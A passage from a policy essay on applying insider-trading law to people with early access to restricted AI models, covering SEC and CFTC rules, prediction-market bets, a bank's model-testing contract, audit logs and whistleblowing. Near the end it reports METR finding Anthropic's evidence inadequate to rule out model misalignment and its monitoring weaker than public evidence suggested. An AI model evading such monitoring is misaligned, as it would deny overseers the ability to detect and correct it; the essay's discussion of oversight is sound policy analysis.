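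Employees whose pay comes in shares still need to sell some. Rule 10b5-1 protects them if they set up a trading plan while they have no material nonpublic information, fix the amounts and dates in advance, and stick to the plan. The SEC tightened the rule in 2022, when these plans came under scrutiny, according to Mondaq's *Insider Trading Enforcement in 2022*. Executives must now wait at least 90 days before the first trade, and other employees 30. Senior researchers at an AI developer may never be without material nonpublic information. Employees can also profit by cancelling a planned sale. If an engineer plans to sell 1,000 shares at $100, learns of a launch that will lift the price to $120 and cancels the sale, the engineer gains $20,000 without making a trade.

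### Rules that don't require a betrayal

Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act lets a listed company recover the profit when a director, officer or owner of more than 10 percent of its shares buys and sells its shares within six months. The rule applies whether or not the person had inside information. A director who buys 1,000 shares at $80 in January and sells them at $100 in May owes the company $20,000. The rule is easy to enforce because these insiders have to report their trades publicly. But it doesn't cover ordinary engineers, and it applies only to shares of the insider's own company, so a director of an AI developer could still bet against a software company.

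An access rule could use the same method. Anyone with access to a model above the threshold would hand over the profit on any position in individual shares or bet on an event that they opened after the model's first use and closed within 30 days of its public release. The rule would apply without proof that they had consulted the model. It would sometimes punish innocent trades, and a trader could avoid it by waiting until day 31 to close the position. But that trader would be exposed to months of unrelated price movements, as investors in Situational Awareness have been.

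Rule 14e-3 is closer to the kind of rule needed for AI access. Once a bidder has taken substantial steps toward a takeover offer, the rule bars anyone from trading on material information that they know, or have reason to know, is secret and came from the bidder or the target. The SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone breached a duty of trust. An AI version could take effect when a restricted model is first put to real use, and cover everyone who learned about the model, directly or indirectly, from the developer, a partner or a government. It would apply to a partner whose contract permits trading, and to someone tipped off by a friend who wanted nothing in return.

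A takeover has one target, but an AI model may affect a thousand companies, and barring everyone who has heard about the model from trading in all of them would be absurd. An AI version of Rule 14e-3 would have to cover only the developer's own shares and those of companies for which the information is specific enough to predict an effect on the price. Rule 14e-3 also exempts the bidder, and an AI version that exempted the developer would leave out the best-informed trader. Congress would have to pass any AI version, because the SEC's power to make Rule 14e-3 covers only takeover offers.

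### Separating the model from the traders

Brokers and investment advisers must have procedures to prevent the misuse of inside information, and the SEC can penalize them for weak procedures even if nobody traded. Michael and colleagues suggest extending these procedures, known as information barriers, to AI by storing each deal team's data separately, encrypting restricted data, and requiring approval before a model uses sensitive material for research. They also point out that a model may stay within the barrier while its users don't. For example, a stock analyst who can question the investment bankers' model has access to information on both sides of the barrier.

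These duties apply to a bank or hedge fund that receives a restricted model, but not to the developer unless it manages other people's investments or becomes a broker. Barriers also do little to constrain executives who oversee both sides.

### Officials who learn about models early

US officials may not trade shares on confidential briefings. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026) explains that the commodities statute extends this ban to futures, options and swaps. Members of Congress, judicial officers and federal employees may not trade on confidential information they learn in their jobs or pass it on to help someone else trade, and the recipient may not knowingly use it. For these markets, the statute therefore closes much of the gap that *Blaszczak* left for tips about government plans. But its list of officials doesn't include foreign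 ones, such as the AISI staff who test American models.

The case against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, the soldier who bet on the fall of Venezuela's president, is the first to test these provisions on a prediction market. He spent just over $30,000 (Akin, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with misusing government information and with commodities fraud (Debevoise, *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy*, 2026). In October, a Manhattan judge was still considering whether the bet was insider trading (Fisher, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, 2026).

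The New York Law Journal's *What 'Van Dyke' Does (and Does Not) Tell Us About the Limits* describes a hypothetical senator who hears about the raid in a closed briefing and places the same bets as Van Dyke. The commodities statute covers both of them, but the senator might be harder to convict because the Constitution limits the use of a legislator's official acts as evidence.

Flat bans avoid such arguments. One Senate bill would bar the president, vice president and members of Congress from trading any event contracts, and senior officials from trading those about matters they work on. The equivalent for AI would bar anyone who helps decide which models may go on sale from owning shares in AI companies or betting on their launches.

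### Whether the rules cover bets on AI releases

The main federal question about an employee's bet on a release date is whether the bet is a swap. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and swaps, modeled its anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, on Rule 10b-5. By statute, a swap can be a contract that pays out on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence, and the release of a leading AI model is such an event.

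Most court rulings so far concern sports, where the commercial consequences are less direct. By April 2026, two federal trial courts had found that sports contracts were swaps and two had found the opposite. In November, a Manhattan judge also ruled that they were not (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). Van Dyke's prosecutors argue that bets on the Venezuelan president's capture "are inherently economic" and are swaps even under the test used by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). If a court accepts that argument, a bet on an AI launch should easily qualify as a swap.

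Rule 180.1 normally requires a breach of duty too. An engineer who has promised secrecy breaches a duty by betting on the developer's launch date, but the developer does not breach one by making the same bet, and the CFTC accepts that traders may use secrets they obtained lawfully. In February, however, the agency suggested that a political candidate who bet on their own candidacy might have broken the rule. The same theory might apply to a developer, which has more control over its launch date than a candidate has over an election. But the CFTC hasn't explained the theory, and Congress may have to settle the matter.

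The rules of Kalshi, a large US prediction market, go further. They bar anyone with access to inside information about an event, or any influence over its outcome, from trading on it, whether or not they betray anyone. That would exclude engineers, partners, testers and the developer itself. Kalshi took back $5,397.58 in profits from a video editor who had traded on inside knowledge, added a $15,000 penalty and suspended the editor for two years, according to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*. Its rules don't cover bets placed on other sites.

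If a court decides that a bet isn't a swap, prosecutors can still charge wire fraud. But in *United States v. Chastain*, the federal appeals court in New York required proof that the secret had commercial value to the company. A launch date probably has such value, since a rival could time its own launch to spoil the company's, but the next model's name may not.

A bill in Congress would stop US exchanges from listing bets on outcomes that someone controls or already knows, unless the event is mainly financial, commercial or economic. Bets on AI launches would probably escape the ban because launches are commercial events, which is also why these bets count as swaps.

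So current US rules probably cover an employee's bet on a registered exchange, but they are much less certain to cover a partner who has permission to use the information.

### Limiting use of the model itself

None of these rules stops a partner from using a security model to design its products. A contract can do so by limiting the partner to a stated purpose, and the developer can enforce that limit by switching off access, without going to court. But a developer has little reason to punish a valuable partner when the misuse harms only the partner's rivals, and those rivals can't enforce a contract they never signed. A fair-access rule should therefore require the purpose limit and let the agency enforce it.

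The agency will need records of how people use the model. A complete log of every request would be expensive to review and would itself contain secrets, so the rule could require detailed entries only for AI research, investment analysis and very large jobs. Size alone is a poor guide to a job's value, because a profitable stock tip might take only $50 of computing power. Each entry would list the user, the purpose, the computing power used and where the output went.

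Trading deserves a stricter limit. The Volcker Rule, part of the 2010 US banking reforms, bars banks from most trading on their own account. A similar law could stop a developer from using a restricted model to choose investments for itself, for a fund it controls or for anyone who shares trading profits with it. The ban would end once a public model was equally good. The developer could still manage its cash and protect itself against currency movements.

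The argument for this ban is that society would lose little, since much of the profit from trading early comes at other investors' expense. But the ban would make some prices less accurate, and it would be hard to apply to a founder's family fund, or to an engineer who remembers the model's analysis and trades from home.

### A bank tests a model

Suppose a bank gets a restricted model for 12 weeks to look for flaws in its payment system. The contract has five terms:

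- Only 20 named members of the security team may use the model, and only to find and fix flaws in software the bank runs.
- The bank, its affiliates and its staff may not trade or bet on anything they learn from the model or about it. A promise of secrecy alone would leave the question raised by the case against Mark Cuban.
- The bank tells a supplier about any flaw in its product within seven days.
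- An auditor chosen by the agency may inspect both the model's logs and the bank's trading records.
- If the bank breaks these terms, it loses access and pays back the profit, with a penalty.

The bank runs the model on separate computers, with no market data and no connection to its research department. In week five, the team finds a serious flaw in software from a publicly traded supplier. The team tells the supplier and the bank's compliance department, which puts the supplier on a secret watch list. Announcing a ban on trading the supplier's shares would alert every trader at the bank, so compliance monitors their trades and steps in only if necessary.

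In week six, the bank's asset-management arm sells $5 million of the supplier's shares. In week nine, the supplier announces the flaw and its shares fall 15 percent, so the sale avoided a loss of $750,000. The auditor checks whether anyone at the asset manager used the model or spoke to the security team, and when the firm decided to sell. A memo from week three recommending the sale because the supplier had lost a customer would be evidence of innocence. If the fund manager had been buying the shares and stopped the day after having lunch with a security engineer, the auditor should refer the case to the SEC.

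The auditor also looks for misuse that produced no suspicious trade. Suppose the team made 10,000 requests, and 20 of them asked the model to value companies. A random sample of 200 requests has about a one in three chance of including any of the 20. If software first picks out the 500 requests that mention company finances, including all 20, a random sample of 200 from those is almost certain to include at least one. But the software might miss a request if someone removes the company's name and calls the accounts a test file.

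### Evidence that enforcement matters

A US court can make an inside trader give back the profit and pay a civil penalty of up to three times that amount. At the maximum penalty, someone who gains $100,000 has a net loss of $300,000 if caught, so the trade is profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below 25 percent. Kalshi's penalty for the video editor gives almost the same break-even chance, 26 percent. Prison and a ruined career add to the deterrent, but a high penalty deters little if people don't expect to face it.

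Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, studied all 103 countries that then had stock markets. Insider-trading laws existed in 87 of them, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. After adjusting for other influences, they found that the cost of equity, which is the cost of capital that companies raise by selling shares, didn't change when a country passed a law but fell by a statistically significant amount after the first prosecution.

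Nobody can observe the cost of equity directly, so estimates of the fall depend on the method used. Even a fall of one percentage point would be valuable. In the earlier example, a one-point difference changed the value of a company earning $10 million a year by $9 million.

The first prosecution may not have caused the fall. In 29 of the 38 countries, it came in 1990 or later, when many governments were also opening their markets to foreign investors. A government that starts prosecuting insiders may also be improving its courts and accounting rules, and statistical adjustments can't account for every such change. Investors may also have responded to the prosecution as a sign of these wider changes.

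*Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness*, a study of 48 countries from 1980 to 2003, found that enforcing insider trading laws for the first time made share prices more informative mainly in developed markets. In emerging markets, prices lost most of the information insiders had contributed and became no more informative overall.

An insider trading law that isn't enforced may do harm. *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2009) found that the cost of equity rose in some countries that passed a law and didn't enforce it. One possible reason is that honest insiders obey the law, so dishonest ones face less competition and earn more. An unenforced rule on AI access could similarly give an advantage to the least scrupulous partner.

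### Detecting breaches

Exchanges and regulators look for unusual trades made before important news, then try to connect the traders to people who knew the news in advance. This works better for shares than for bets made from anonymous wallets. Monitoring trades can't detect a developer that uses a secret model to build a successor or enter a customer's industry, since neither involves a trade.

For those uses, an inspector needs the developer's logs, and the developer could alter them. One safeguard is for the developer to send the agency a short digital fingerprint of each day's log. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, but if anyone later changes an entry, the log will no longer match the fingerprint. This check would miss work that an employee never logged, so inspectors should also compare the logs with the total computing power used.

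Outside auditors can misuse what they see. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes an alleged case involving one of the largest accounting firms. Testers and auditors of AI companies should therefore accept the same trading limits as the staff they check.

They also depend on the company for access. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, mainly because their capabilities were limited. But METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

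METR could judge Anthropic more accurately than the public could, but only because Anthropic cooperated. Readers can't check whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions in METR's November study, and a developer with more to hide could refuse the audit. An auditor of fair access would therefore need a legal right to see the records and publish its conclusions, and an independent official would need to decide disputes over redactions.

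Employees may notice problems that auditors miss. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

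Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, but evaluators also need candid answers from staff. When the company alone decides whether an employee leaked secrets or just answered candidly, cautious employees will say less, even if its decision was correct. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

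Existing whistleblower protections would cover only some reports about AI access. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of large penalties and forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting to it. An engineer who reports a colleague's share trading can rely on these rules, but one who reports that a partner got access to a model as a favor probably can't. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to their superiors, so it wouldn't cover a report to an outside evaluator such as METR. A fair-access law should protect employees who report to the agency or its auditors, state what employees may show them, and let someone outside the company rule on any dismissal that follows.

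### Signs that a rule exists only on paper

- The compliance department has never refused a trade.
- The trading policy covers the developer's own shares but not other companies' shares or bets.
- Contracts allow audits, but nobody has carried one out.
- The developer can edit its own logs, or chooses which of them the auditor sees.
- Fines are smaller than the profits, or the company pays them for the person responsible.
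- The agency has granted every request to extend a restriction.
- Employees have a hotline, but those who used it no longer work there.
- Years pass without a case, and the agency has no staff looking for one. If inspectors search regularly and find nothing, the rule may be working.
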